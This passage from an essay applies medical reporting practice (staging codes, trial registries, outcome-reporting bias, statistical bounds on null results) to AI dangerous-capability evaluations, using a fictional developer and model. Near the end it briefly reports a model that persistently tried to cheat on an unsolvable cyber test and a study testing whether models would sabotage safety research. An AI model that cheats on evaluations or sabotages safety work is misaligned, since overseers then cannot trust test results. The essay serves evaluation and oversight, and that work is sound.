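| *Not assessed* | Nobody tested this model for the risk or assessed it in any other way | The size of the risk is unknown | That the developer had grounds to think it small | `not-performed`, `notasked` |
| *Assessed, below threshold* | A test able to detect the danger gave a result below the threshold | This model fell short of the threshold under the stated conditions | That the risk is zero, or that a later version would also fall short | pN0 |
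| *Assessed, at or above threshold* | The result reached the threshold | The model has the ability that calls for added safeguards or a delay | That it will cause harm, or that the safeguards will fail | N1 to N3 |
| *Assessed, inconclusive* | Somebody ran a test, but it could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one | The question is still open | That the model is probably safe because nothing alarming turned up | "Inconclusive" on a blood test |
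| *Assessed, result withheld* | A result exists, and the developer has deliberately kept it out of the report | There is a result that a regulator could ask to see | That the result was good | `masked`, `withheld` |
| *Carried over* | The conclusion rests on tests of a different model or an earlier version, which the developer names | What the earlier tests found, and why the developer thinks it still applies | That anybody tested this model | None; a copied note with its source and date is similar |
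| *Not applicable* | A stated fact about this model rules the risk out | The developer considered the risk and gave a reason that readers can check | That the reason will hold after the product changes | `not-applicable` |

Cancer staging uses a single code, NX, both when nobody examined the lymph nodes and when an examination gave no clear answer. Separate labels are better for AI risks because the two cases have different remedies, as with Northmoor's missing manipulation result.

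*Below threshold* should be reported with numbers, just as pathologists report pN0 with the number of lymph nodes examined. "Below threshold (3 of 50 tasks; threshold 20)" is only slightly longer than the label alone and shows readers how close the model came. Even a very low score doesn't qualify for this label if the report gives no threshold or the test was weak.

*Result withheld* does not necessarily mean the result was bad, though readers will be tempted to assume so. HL7 warns against that assumption for its own `withheld` code, since the reason may be a general policy. Under the theory of voluntary disclosure, readers have more reason for suspicion if the developer chose to withhold the result after seeing it. A developer can answer that suspicion by showing that it decided to withhold the result beforehand. HL7 also notes that using its `masked` code may itself breach confidentiality,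 because it reveals that there is something to hide. If naming a particular test would help an attacker, the developer can apply *result withheld* to the broader risk instead.

The reason for marking a risk *not applicable* has to be as firm as the ones doctors use. UICC lets doctors treat NX (lymph nodes cannot be assessed) as N0 (no spread to the lymph nodes) for a carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not invaded the surrounding tissue, because spread to the nodes is inconsistent with that diagnosis. The fact that Wren 3 only answers typed questions is a less firm reason for ruling out sabotage, because it no longer holds once Northmoor gives the model tools.

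### Choosing a label

Someone who knows what the testing team did should take these steps in order and stop at the first label that fits.

1. Does a stated fact about the model make the risk impossible? If so, write *not applicable*.
2. Did anyone test this model and get usable results? If not, write *carried over* if the conclusion rests on named tests of another model or version, and *not assessed* if it doesn't.
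3. Do the results settle which side of the threshold the model is on? If not, write *assessed, inconclusive*.
4. Can the developer safely publish which side that is? If not, write *assessed, result withheld*.
5. Write *assessed, below threshold* or *assessed, at or above threshold*.

In step 2, an expert panel counts as a test if it followed a written method and could have reached the opposite conclusion, but an informal opinion doesn't count. Step 3 comes before step 4 so that a developer can't pass off a weak test as a secret one. Step 4 covers only which side of the threshold the result fell on, because a developer can often publish that much while keeping dangerous details private.

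A flawed test can still settle the question in step 3 if its flaw could only have lowered the score. For example, if testers put little effort into elicitation and the model still reached the threshold, the label is *at or above threshold*, because more effort would probably not have made the model look safer. A high score does not settle the question if harmless models also pass the test.

If a developer ran several tests for one risk, a single sound result at or above the threshold should decide the label. Similarly, under AJCC rules, when a patient has several tumours in one organ, doctors record the most advanced one and add the number of tumours in brackets, as in T2(5).

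#### A test run only with safeguards on

Suppose Northmoor asks Wren 3 a hundred questions about biological weapons while its filters are running. The threshold is 60 correct answers, and Wren 3 gets 4. Either a harmless model or a dangerous model behind good filters would score about 4, so the label is *assessed, inconclusive*. If Wren 3 had scored 70 despite the filters, the label would be *assessed, at or above threshold*.

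Cancer doctors face a similar problem when a patient has chemotherapy before surgery. The AJCC describes a stage III breast cancer that shrinks until only carcinoma in situ is left. Recording it as stage 0 would be "grossly misleading", so doctors keep the original stage and record the later finding separately, with the prefix y. Northmoor can do the same by adding a second row, "biological weapons, with safeguards". This row needs its own threshold, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that get past the filters, and a test in which skilled people try hard to bypass the filters.

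Unlike doctors, who can't return a patient to their condition before chemotherapy, Northmoor can switch off the filters and run the test again, so it has little excuse for leaving the first row inconclusive.

#### A test abandoned halfway

CISMeF's *CDISC SDTM Not Done Terminology* defines NOT DONE to cover an examination nobody completed as well as one nobody started, so trial staff would enter it for a test that stopped halfway. Gress (2021), in *AJCC TNM Staging System*, takes a similar view of unfinished treatment. She argues that seven days of a drug whose full course lasts about 180 days don't count as treatment, just as one antibiotic pill out of 30 doesn't.

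An AI developer shouldn't be free to mark a risk *not assessed* once it has seen any scores, because it could stop a test when the results began to look bad and then use that label. If the test broke down before producing a usable score, *not assessed* is accurate, and the report should mention the failed attempt. Otherwise, the label depends on what can be concluded from the partial score.

Suppose a cyberattack test has 50 tasks, and a model reaches the threshold by completing 20.

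| When the test stopped | Possible final scores | Label |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 tasks, with 21 completed | 21 to 41 | *Assessed, at or above threshold* |
| After 30 tasks, with 6 completed | 6 to 26 | *Assessed, inconclusive* |
| After 40 tasks, with 6 completed | 6 to 16 | *Assessed, below threshold*, if the full test was strong enough |

The label in the middle row may seem harsh, since the model completed one task in five and would have needed 14 of the last 20 to reach the threshold. If it had the same one-in-five chance on each remaining task, the odds of that would be about two in a million. But the calculation fails if the remaining tasks were easier or of a different type, or if staff stopped because they liked the score so far. To get the better label, a developer has to show that the tasks ran in random order and that the decision to stop had nothing to do with the results, which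 will usually be harder than finishing the test.

### Where the medical analogy is weak

Doctors know what they are supposed to examine. The AJCC manual has a chapter for each main type of cancer. Each chapter defines T, N and M and gives the number of lymph nodes a pathologist should expect to examine. Other guidelines cover scans. A missing N is easy to notice because almost every solid tumour should have one.

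A risk gets a status label only if it is on the list. AI developers write their own lists, and two developers with similar models may list different risks. They also have less evidence to work from than AJCC and UICC, which revise their cancer staging system every six to eight years using data on patients whose outcomes doctors already know. AI developers have seen few of the disasters they are trying to predict, and a new model may have abilities that nobody had in mind when writing the list.

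## Listing tests in advance and accounting for each one afterwards

Before a clinical trial begins, its researchers write a protocol that sets out the outcomes, which are the things they will measure, and how and when they will measure them. The trial's main conclusion will rest on the primary outcomes, of which there are usually one or two, and the others are secondary. The protocol for a headache drug trial might name pain after two hours as the primary outcome and list nausea, sleep and days off work as secondary ones. If the published article covers only pain and nausea, readers would need the protocol to see that sleep and days off work are missing.

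Selective outcome reporting means publishing only some of the outcomes a study measured, and choosing them after seeing the results. Medical researchers had long suspected their colleagues of it, but until 2004 they had little direct evidence beyond individual cases.

### Comparing published trials with their protocols

*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used protocols kept by the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark, which had to approve trials before they started. The files for 1994 and 1995 held protocols for 274 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Researchers had published 102 of these trials, in 122 articles. The protocols and articles together named 3,736 outcomes.

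Chan and colleagues counted an outcome as incompletely reported if the articles gave too little data to combine it with results from other trials. In the median trial, 50% of benefit outcomes and 65% of harm outcomes were incompletely reported. Of the 72 trials that measured harms, 43 had at least one harm outcome that was missing from all of their articles.

Researchers were more likely to report an outcome in full if its result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between the groups. Compared with non-significant results, significant ones had 2.4 times the odds of full reporting for benefits and 4.7 times the odds for harms. For example, if a non-significant harm result had a 50% chance of full reporting, a significant one would have an 82% chance. The 4.7 figure is rough (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12) because only 18 trials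 could contribute to it.

A missing harm result does not always mean a hidden danger. Most of the missing harm results showed no clear difference between the groups. Some of these would have reassured readers, and others came from trials too small to detect a difference.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out. Only 49 of the 102 replied, and 42 of those said they had not, although Chan and colleagues had clear evidence of unreported outcomes in all 42 trials. Some of these researchers may have forgotten, since their protocols were years old by then. Those who gave reasons for omitting a benefit outcome most often mentioned a lack of statistical significance, journal space or clinical importance. A regulator who asks Northmoor whether it left anything out of the Wren 3 report should expect an answer about as unreliable as these, even from honest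 staff.

Primary outcomes also had major discrepancies between protocol and article in 51 (62%) of the 82 trials that defined one. Researchers demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, dropped one in 20, and added one that the protocol did not mention in 11. They formally amended a primary outcome with the ethics committee in only two trials.

*Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) later found similar results in five studies that had followed trials from protocol to publication. Depending on the study, 40% to 62% of trials had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. In three studies, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones. The review didn't average these figures because the studies differed too much in design. The top of the range may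 be too high for harms in general, since *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* found a factor of 1.9 for harm outcomes.

Switching outcomes matters because test results vary by chance. Suppose a developer has four tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a dangerous model reaches the threshold on each test 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the model has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of falling short on at least one. A developer that chooses which test to publish after seeing all four results can therefore report the dangerous model as "below threshold" more than half the time without falsifying any data.

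Researchers can also keep the outcome and change how they analyse it. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 22 studies of such changes. For instance, a plan might include every patient in the analysis, while the article leaves out those who stopped taking the drug. The studies show that plans and articles differ, but not why, because none tested whether researchers had picked the more flattering analysis. AI developers have similar choices. A model may solve 12% of a set of hacking tasks at the first attempt and 40% within ten attempts, and a developer who chooses to report only the lower figure withholds important information from readers.

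### Antidepressants: a regulator's files against the journals

Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to get a new drug approved, so the FDA's files are a nearly complete list of these trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used those files to check the published record for 12 antidepressants.

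The FDA had 74 studies and considered 38 of them positive, of which journals published 37. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues judged to convey a positive result, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full data did. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to companies not submitting their results and how much to journals rejecting them.

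Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%. But for one of the four drugs, vilazodone, journals had published two trials, both positive, while the FDA's files contained five more, all negative.

Readers of Anthropic's system cards have no such file to compare with the results the company publishes. The antidepressant studies suggest that someone other than the developer needs to hold a full list of tests, though the list doesn't have to be public from the start.

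### What happened when outsiders asked for corrections

By 2015 most leading journals had promised to prevent selective reporting. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether five of these journals kept that promise in every trial they published over six weeks. All five had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change their planned outcomes after a trial has started if they declare the change and give reasons. *COMPare* therefore counted every openly declared change as correct, whatever the reason.

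Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of these letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

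That journal also had the highest share of the five for trials with a publicly available protocol written before the trial, at 19 of 22. It correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, but only 190 of 404 secondary ones. A public protocol seems to protect the primary outcome, which everybody looks at, much more than the eighteen or so secondary outcomes in each trial, which often include harms. Similarly, a risk report might give a sound account of biological weapons but a patchy one of manipulation and sabotage.

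Checking also takes work. COMPare spent between one and seven hours on each trial, with a second researcher repeating the first one's work and a senior colleague reviewing it. A 319-page system card is much longer than a trial report, so few outsiders will check every release unless the developer supplies a table matching each planned test to the page with its result.

### Classifying a result that is missing

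Often the protocol isn't available, so a reader has to judge from the report alone why an outcome is missing. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010) developed a method for this called ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials) in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials*. It was designed for people writing systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on one medical question. These reviewers sort each missing outcome by whether the researchers clearly measured it, probably measured it, probably didn't or clearly didn't. They then rate the risk that the researchers left the result out because of what it showed.

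*Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) gives separate codes for benefits and harms. The harm codes suit AI risk reports better. The table shows seven of them with invented AI equivalents.

| Code | What the trial report shows | AI equivalent | Risk of selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The researchers compared the groups but say only that the difference was not significant | "The model showed no concerning ability", with no score | High |
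| R1 | They clearly measured the harm but give no result | The methods section describes a test that the results section never mentions | High |
| S1 | They probably measured it but give only a total for all harms | "Overall risk is low" | High |
| S2 | They probably measured it but mention no harms at all | A release with no risk section, from a developer that normally runs such tests | High |
| T1 | They report every other harm in full, and this one probably never occurred | Full results for eleven kinds of incident in a monitored trial, and silence on a twelfth | Low |
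| U | They probably didn't measure it | No sign that anybody has ever run such a test | Low |
| V | They state that they didn't measure it | *Not assessed* | None |

Suppose a researcher outside Northmoor wants to classify the missing manipulation result for Wren 3. She could go about it like this.

1. **Draw up a grid.** She gives each model a row and each risk a column, and includes Wren 3 even though it has no manipulation result. Reviewers in medicine often make the mistake of excluding a trial because it has "no relevant outcome data", which removes the gap from view. In her grid, Wren 2 and two rival models have manipulation scores and Wren 3 has a blank.
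2. **Look for other evidence and ask.** She searches the appendices, the company's blog and the report's earlier versions, and writes to Northmoor. If Northmoor sends the score, she fills in the blank. If it says that it has nothing to send, she makes a note of the answer but keeps looking, given how the Danish researchers replied.
3. **Check whether Northmoor clearly ran the test.** If the methods section mentions 200 volunteers who discussed an election with Wren 3, and no result follows, the code is R1 and she can stop.
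4. **Otherwise, judge whether it probably did.** Northmoor's framework names manipulation, it tested Wren 2, and its rivals run such tests. She also looks for results that could only come from the same data. In a review of the epilepsy drug topiramate, all the trials in the original review reported how many patients had half as many seizures, but only six fully reported how many had none. Anyone who has counted seizures can work out both. If Northmoor reports how persuasive volunteers found Wren 3, it probably also has the data to say whether they changed their minds. The code is S1, because "Overall risk is low" could include a manipulation result.
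5. **Get a second opinion.** A colleague classifies the gap separately, they settle any disagreement, and they publish their reasons with the code.

If step 4 had instead turned up no earlier test and no sign of one at rival companies, the code would have been U. The "low" rating attached to U refers to the risk that Northmoor hid a result, not the risk that Wren 3 is dangerous. In ORBIT, only an open admission that no test was run gets a better rating, so someone summarizing the ratings carelessly could report an untested model as safe.

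ORBIT's judgements are fairly accurate in medicine. Kirkham and colleagues checked their 2010 classifications of unmentioned outcomes against the replies of 62 researchers. They had correctly flagged 88% of the biased omissions and cleared 80% of the unbiased ones. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common biased omissions are. If 30 of 100 omissions are biased, the method flags about 26 of those and 14 of the 70 unbiased ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. It would probably do worse on AI reports, because developers are still working out what to measure for manipulation, whereas a specialist in epilepsy knows what epilepsy trials normally measure.

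Some real cases can be classified without guesswork. The missing results for Grok 4 fall under R1, because an adviser to xAI said that the company had run dangerous-capability tests on the model but gave no results. Meta and Amazon also said that they had tested Llama 4 and Nova, respectively, for dangerous capabilities, but didn't publish the results alongside the models. A statement that tests were run isn't evidence that the model is safe, and a reader who treats it as evidence is assuming a result that the developer chose not to publish.

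### Harms that vanish between plan and publication

Medical researchers have been worse at reporting harms than benefits, which leaves gaps in systematic reviews of their trials. In a study that Kirkham and colleagues cite, 252 of 322 systematic reviews lacked data on their main harm outcome from at least one trial that should have supplied it.

The topiramate review shows how selective reporting can change a conclusion. The published data suggested that patients on the drug were 1.5 times as likely to suffer nausea and vomiting, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 3.15, which is compatible with no effect. After a statistical adjustment for results that had probably gone missing selectively, the estimate rose to 1.9, with an interval from 1.08 to 3.59. The adjustment also lowered the drug's estimated benefit, from making freedom from seizures 3.4 times as likely to making it 2.7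 times as likely. Because the adjustment relies on the ORBIT codes and on assumptions about why results go missing, the adjusted figures are best read as a reason for caution about the published ones.

*Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening* (Bie, Martiny and colleagues, 2025) examined how 24 screening trials reported harms and compared the reports with the trial protocols where it could. An earlier review had identified 17 types of physical harm from screening, including bleeding and perforation of the bowel. The median trial reported four of them, and none reported more than eight. Bie and colleagues found protocols for 15 of the trials, and seven of those 15 deviated from their protocols on harms. Their definition of a deviation covers trials that left out a harm listed in the protocol, such as perforation, and also trials whose protocols never specified how harms would be reported.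 The second kind is a fault in the plan, and it makes it impossible to tell whether the report left anything out.

The main CONSORT guideline has a single item on harms. A separate checklist from 2004 asked for more, but researchers did not apply it consistently. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a version that changes 13 items and adds three. The new version builds harms into the ordinary checklist for a trial report, so authors have to address them wherever they address benefits. They should fully define the harms they planned to measure, say how and when they measured them, and give reasons for any change. If they report a harm they had not planned to measure, they should explain how they found it and how they decided to include it.

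Many trials don't meet the new checklist's standard. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* applied it to 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that 14 had adequately defined their planned benefits and harms. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found that three of eight trials had done so. Most of these trials predate the checklist, so the figures describe the problem it addresses but can't show whether it works.

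AI risk reports, or at least their parts on dangerous capabilities, don't have to divide space between benefits and harms. But the rule about definitions still applies. "We will assess manipulation" is as vague as a protocol's promise to "monitor safety", because a developer could keep either promise by doing almost anything.

### How trial registries work

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before it starts, including the outcomes they plan to measure. The registry dates the entry and keeps earlier versions, so if someone changes the primary outcome halfway through, anyone can look up the original. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US government, is the best known.

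Medical journals did much to make trial registration normal. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. A 2007 US law required researchers to report results for many drug and device trials. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' full study reports online, including protocols. A researcher who fails to register a trial can therefore lose the chance to publish it in these journals, and a company may also face regulatory action.

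Chan and Hróbjartsson (2018), in *Promoting public access to clinical trial protocols*, point out that almost half of the trials without an industry sponsor fall outside the legal requirements. Registry entries are also short and sometimes wrong. In one study of cancer trials that they cite, registry entries revealed only 75% of the switched primary outcomes that the full protocols revealed. They therefore want researchers to publish both the original protocol from before the trial and the final version with a list of amendments. If only the final version is public, a researcher can change the plan after a first look at the data and present the changed plan as the original.

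Where protocols are public, trials now seem to report their planned primary outcomes fairly consistently. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) covered late-stage cancer trials published in five leading journals between 2013 and 2015. Only eight of 215 trials (3.7%) had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, against 62% in the Danish trials of the 1990s. This comparison makes the newer trials look somewhat better than it should, because Liang and colleagues used the latest version of each protocol, didn't check secondary outcomes and could not examine trials whose protocols were missing. Reporting is less consistent across medicine as a whole. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018) found studies in which between 14% and 100% of trials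 reported outcomes inconsistently.

Readers' access to trial protocols depended a good deal on how each journal published them. All five journals in the cancer study had a policy of making protocols public, yet readers could get them for only 63% of the trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* attached protocols to its articles, and they were available for 98% of its trials. *Lancet Oncology* relied on links, which were often missing or dead, and protocols were available for only about 23%. An AI developer that lists its planned tests should therefore put the list in the risk report itself rather than link to it.

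The antidepressant figures also improved after registration became normal, but registration may not explain all of the improvement. The newer trials were about three times as large as the older ones, and there were only 15 negative ones to judge by.

### Safety frameworks as advance lists

Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to a protocol, but they usually don't specify which test the developer will run, on which version of the model, or what score will count as reaching the threshold. Anthropic's engineering test, with its 85% mark, comes closer to a protocol than the company's threshold for novel biological weapons, which has no such number.

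An entry that did the work of a trial registration could still be short. Northmoor's entry for manipulation might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of volunteers who change their stated view on a local tax after a 20-minute conversation |
| Comparison | 200 volunteers talk to Wren 3, and 200 read a leaflet written by a professional campaigner |
| Model | The version intended for release, with safeguards off |
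| Elicitation | At least two weeks of work on the instructions given to the model |
| Threshold | Wren 3 changes at least 15 percentage points more minds than the leaflet |
| Publication | The score in full; the instructions to a government institute only |

The last row lets Northmoor show later that it decided what to withhold before it had a result.

Afterwards the developer accounts for every test on the list. If Northmoor registered 12 tests, for example, its report might give scores for nine, mark one as withheld, and explain that staff didn't run the other two because a supplier failed to deliver the laboratory equipment. If the report accounted for only 11, readers could check the list and ask about the missing test. The list makes it harder to omit a test unnoticed, though it doesn't prove that anyone ran the tests on it.

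A developer could also limit what it has to account for by registering very few tests. Medicine has a partial answer in core outcome sets, lists of outcomes that specialists agree every trial in their field should measure. Dermatologists have written them for several skin conditions. A core set for AI would list the minimum risks that every developer of a powerful model has to cover, and each company could add more. It would make the grid in the ORBIT example far easier to fill in, because a blank would clearly depart from the norm.

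### Changing the threshold between reports

Even if a developer runs every test it planned, moving the threshold can change what the results mean. In 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company describes the new wording as a clarification, but a critic says it raises the threshold.

Under the rule COMPare used, a developer may change a measure if it declares and explains the change. Anthropic has openly called the rewording a clarification, which is better than changing the text without comment. But the rule was designed for counting undeclared changes, and it doesn't settle the dispute because COMPare deliberately didn't judge whether anyone's reasons were good.

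If a developer applied both the old and new wordings of a threshold to the same results, readers could see whether the change altered any verdicts, even though they can't check what the developer meant by the old wording. Suppose Northmoor's old threshold was "substantially helps a team of experts" and its new one is "lets a team do without its scarcest expert". In an exercise with Wren 3, five of eight expert teams produce much better plans, but only one of eight teams without a virologist produces a workable plan. Wren 3 is then at the threshold under the old wording and probably below it under the new one. Northmoor may call the new wording a clarification, but it has changed the verdict. If both wordings gave the same verdict for Wren 3 and every earlier model, the critic would have much less to object to.

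Raising a threshold isn't necessarily wrong, since the old one may have been so low that a model could reach it by doing what a search engine does. The timing of the change matters more. A developer that changes the wording before testing a model can't know who will benefit, but one that has already seen the scores should report its conclusion under both the old and new wording, at least in the first report after the change.

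When OpenAI retired two saturated tests before the Astra card, it named them and gave its reason, as the CONSORT guidelines recommend for a trial that drops an outcome. It would also have been useful to run the old tests on the new model one last time, so that readers could compare the results with those from the new tests.

### Where registration fits AI badly

A clinical trial takes years and needs only one registration, whereas Anthropic published system cards in June, July, September, October and November 2026. Writing a new protocol for every model would either delay releases or become a formality, with staff copying the previous one. It would be more practical for the developer to register a standing plan once and add a short dated entry for each model, listing what has changed. Staff might still copy old entries, as happens in medical records, so each entry should record that somebody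 has reviewed the plan for the new model and list any ability that the previous model lacked.

A clinical trial also has a clear start, when the first patient enrolls, and hospital records show the date. An AI developer tests many unfinished versions of a model during training, and a test may take an afternoon. The developer could run a test privately, see a low score, and register a plan for it the next morning. A registration date proves little unless the developer keeps computer logs of when its tests ran and lets an auditor check the date against them.

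Some tests can't be planned in advance. A model may turn out to have an unexpected ability two weeks before release, and the test that staff put together in that time may be the most important in the report. A registry that treated late tests as illegitimate would do harm. Medicine has the same problem with side effects that nobody predicted, and the CONSORT Harms checklist calls for authors to explain how they found them. Some of the research on selective reporting was also unplanned. Bie and colleagues had no separate protocol for their study of screening harms because they noticed the poor reporting only while working on something else. COMPare added two measures at the end of its project and said so. A risk report should label a late test as late and explain what prompted it.

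Late tests deserve more suspicion when their results are reassuring. If Northmoor's planned cyber test gives a score above the threshold and a new test, designed the following week, gives one below it, the planned test's result should decide the label unless Northmoor can show what was wrong with that test. A late test that reveals a danger doesn't deserve this extra suspicion, because a developer has little to gain from inventing a danger.

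Publishing the plan also carries risks. Test questions that appear online may end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score, and a detailed plan for a weapons test might help an attacker. For trials in which participants must not know the details, Chan and Hróbjartsson suggest a "lockbox", where researchers deposit the protocol before the trial and the registry releases it later. AI developers could deposit their plans with a government institute. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters that anyone can later use to confirm that the document hasn't changed. But a developer could publish hashes of five different plans and disclose only the plan that matched its results. To prevent this, the registry has to show how many plans a developer has registered for each model and require it to disclose all of them, at least to an auditor.

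Competition is a weaker reason for keeping test plans secret. Drug companies also argued that early disclosure would help their competitors, but the European Medicines Agency and US courts concluded that protocols contain very little commercially confidential information. Some AI test plans may be more sensitive, for example if they reveal an ability the company hasn't announced, but the lockbox would cover those.

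Enforcement is the hardest part to copy. Journal editors could make registration a condition of publication because researchers needed to publish in their journals. AI developers publish risk reports on their own websites, so no editor can reject them. A regulator could take the editors' place by enforcing the EU's duty to report all relevant results, though compliance is easier to check against a list of tests made beforehand. Large customers have some power too. The bank that wants Wren 3 to answer its clients could ask for Northmoor's list of planned tests before signing a contract, then compare the list with the eventual report.

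## Showing that a negative result is strong enough to count

Suppose Northmoor listed its tests in advance, ran all of them and published every score, and all the scores were low. Readers still need to know whether a dangerous model would have scored higher. If so, the low scores support the label *assessed, below threshold*, but if it could easily have scored the same, they support only *assessed, inconclusive*.

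The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors about this problem in a 1995 *BMJ* article, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Researchers often called a trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments, and readers concluded that the treatments worked equally well. But many such trials had too few patients to detect a difference that doctors would care about.

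*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* describes the same confusion in research on brief help for heavy drinkers. A trial that finds no significant benefit may show that the help doesn't work, or it may be inconclusive. Researchers who mistake evidence that the help doesn't work for an inconclusive result waste money on further trials. In AI the opposite mistake is worse, because a developer that takes an inconclusive result as evidence of safety may release a dangerous model.

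### How much a clean score rules out

Suppose Wren 3 tries a certain kind of cyberattack n times and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit is

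p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The last column uses a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

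Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. Even an upper limit of 3% on the success rate may not be reassuring, because attackers can try again. With a 3% chance each time, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success.

A developer can calculate a similar upper limit when the model has a few successes. If the model completes 3 of 50 tasks, the limit is 15%, so the model is clearly below a threshold of 20 tasks (40%). If it completes 3 of 10 tasks, the limit is 61%. That score is below a threshold of 4 tasks (also 40%), but the limit is above it, so the developer should report the result as inconclusive.

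These limits assume independent attempts, but test questions are often related. Suppose a 100-question test covers ten topics with ten near-identical questions on each, and a model that knows a topic gets all ten right. A score of zero then amounts to only ten independent failures, so the limit is 26% rather than 3%.

For weaker relationships, survey statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 questions count as about 18 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 15%. A developer can't estimate ρ from a score of zero, because every answer is the same, so it has to use results from other models.

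One fault can also make every attempt fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A less persistent model might have scored zero, and repeating the test would not have made that score informative. To avoid this, a developer can first check that a skilled person, or a model known to have the ability, can solve the tasks.

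Refusals also reduce the number of useful attempts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused the tasks. If a model refuses 60 tasks out of 100 and behaves well on the other 40, the upper limit on its sabotage rate is 7%, not the 3% that 100 tasks without sabotage would give. The refusals are evidence of how the model behaves, but not of what it would have done if it had agreed to help.

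### How often a test misses a dangerous model

A model may fail every task in a test and still be dangerous if the tasks leave out the ability that matters. Readers therefore need to know how often the test misses dangerous models. They can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much risk remains after a clean result.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, and a test that never raises a false alarm. All 800 harmless models pass. If the test catches 60% of the dangerous models, the other 80 pass too. That makes 880 clean results, and 80 of them (9.1%) belong to dangerous models. If the test catches 95%, only ten dangerous models pass, and the remaining risk is 10 in 810, or 1.2%. In general, if d is the share of models that are dangerous and s is the share of those that the test catches, the remaining risk is

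d(1 − s) ÷ [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)]

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Remaining risk if it was 20% before the test | Remaining risk if it was 50% before the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The last column applies to a model that readers already had good reason to fear, perhaps because its predecessor came close to the threshold. Even after a clean result on the 60% test, this model poses more risk than the first model did before testing.

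A second test helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. Two independent tests that each catch 60% would together miss 32 of the 200 dangerous models, leaving a risk of 3.8%. But if both tests contain only textbook questions, they may miss the same 80 models, and the risk stays at 9.1%.

AISI used a monitor to search test records for cheating. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, staff checked it against examples of cheating that they had found by hand. Researchers check medical tests in a similar way, by trying them on patients known to have the disease. Even so, AISI calls its published counts lower bounds.

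Developers have few models that everyone agrees are dangerous, but they can train older models to have a dangerous skill and see whether the test flags them. If the test flags ten out of ten such models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failed attacks. In the 20% example, a miss rate that high would leave a risk of 6.1%.

The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 has the same gap. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict but isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. To settle that, Anthropic would have to show that the exercise gives a different result for a model that has made the jump, rather than add participants.

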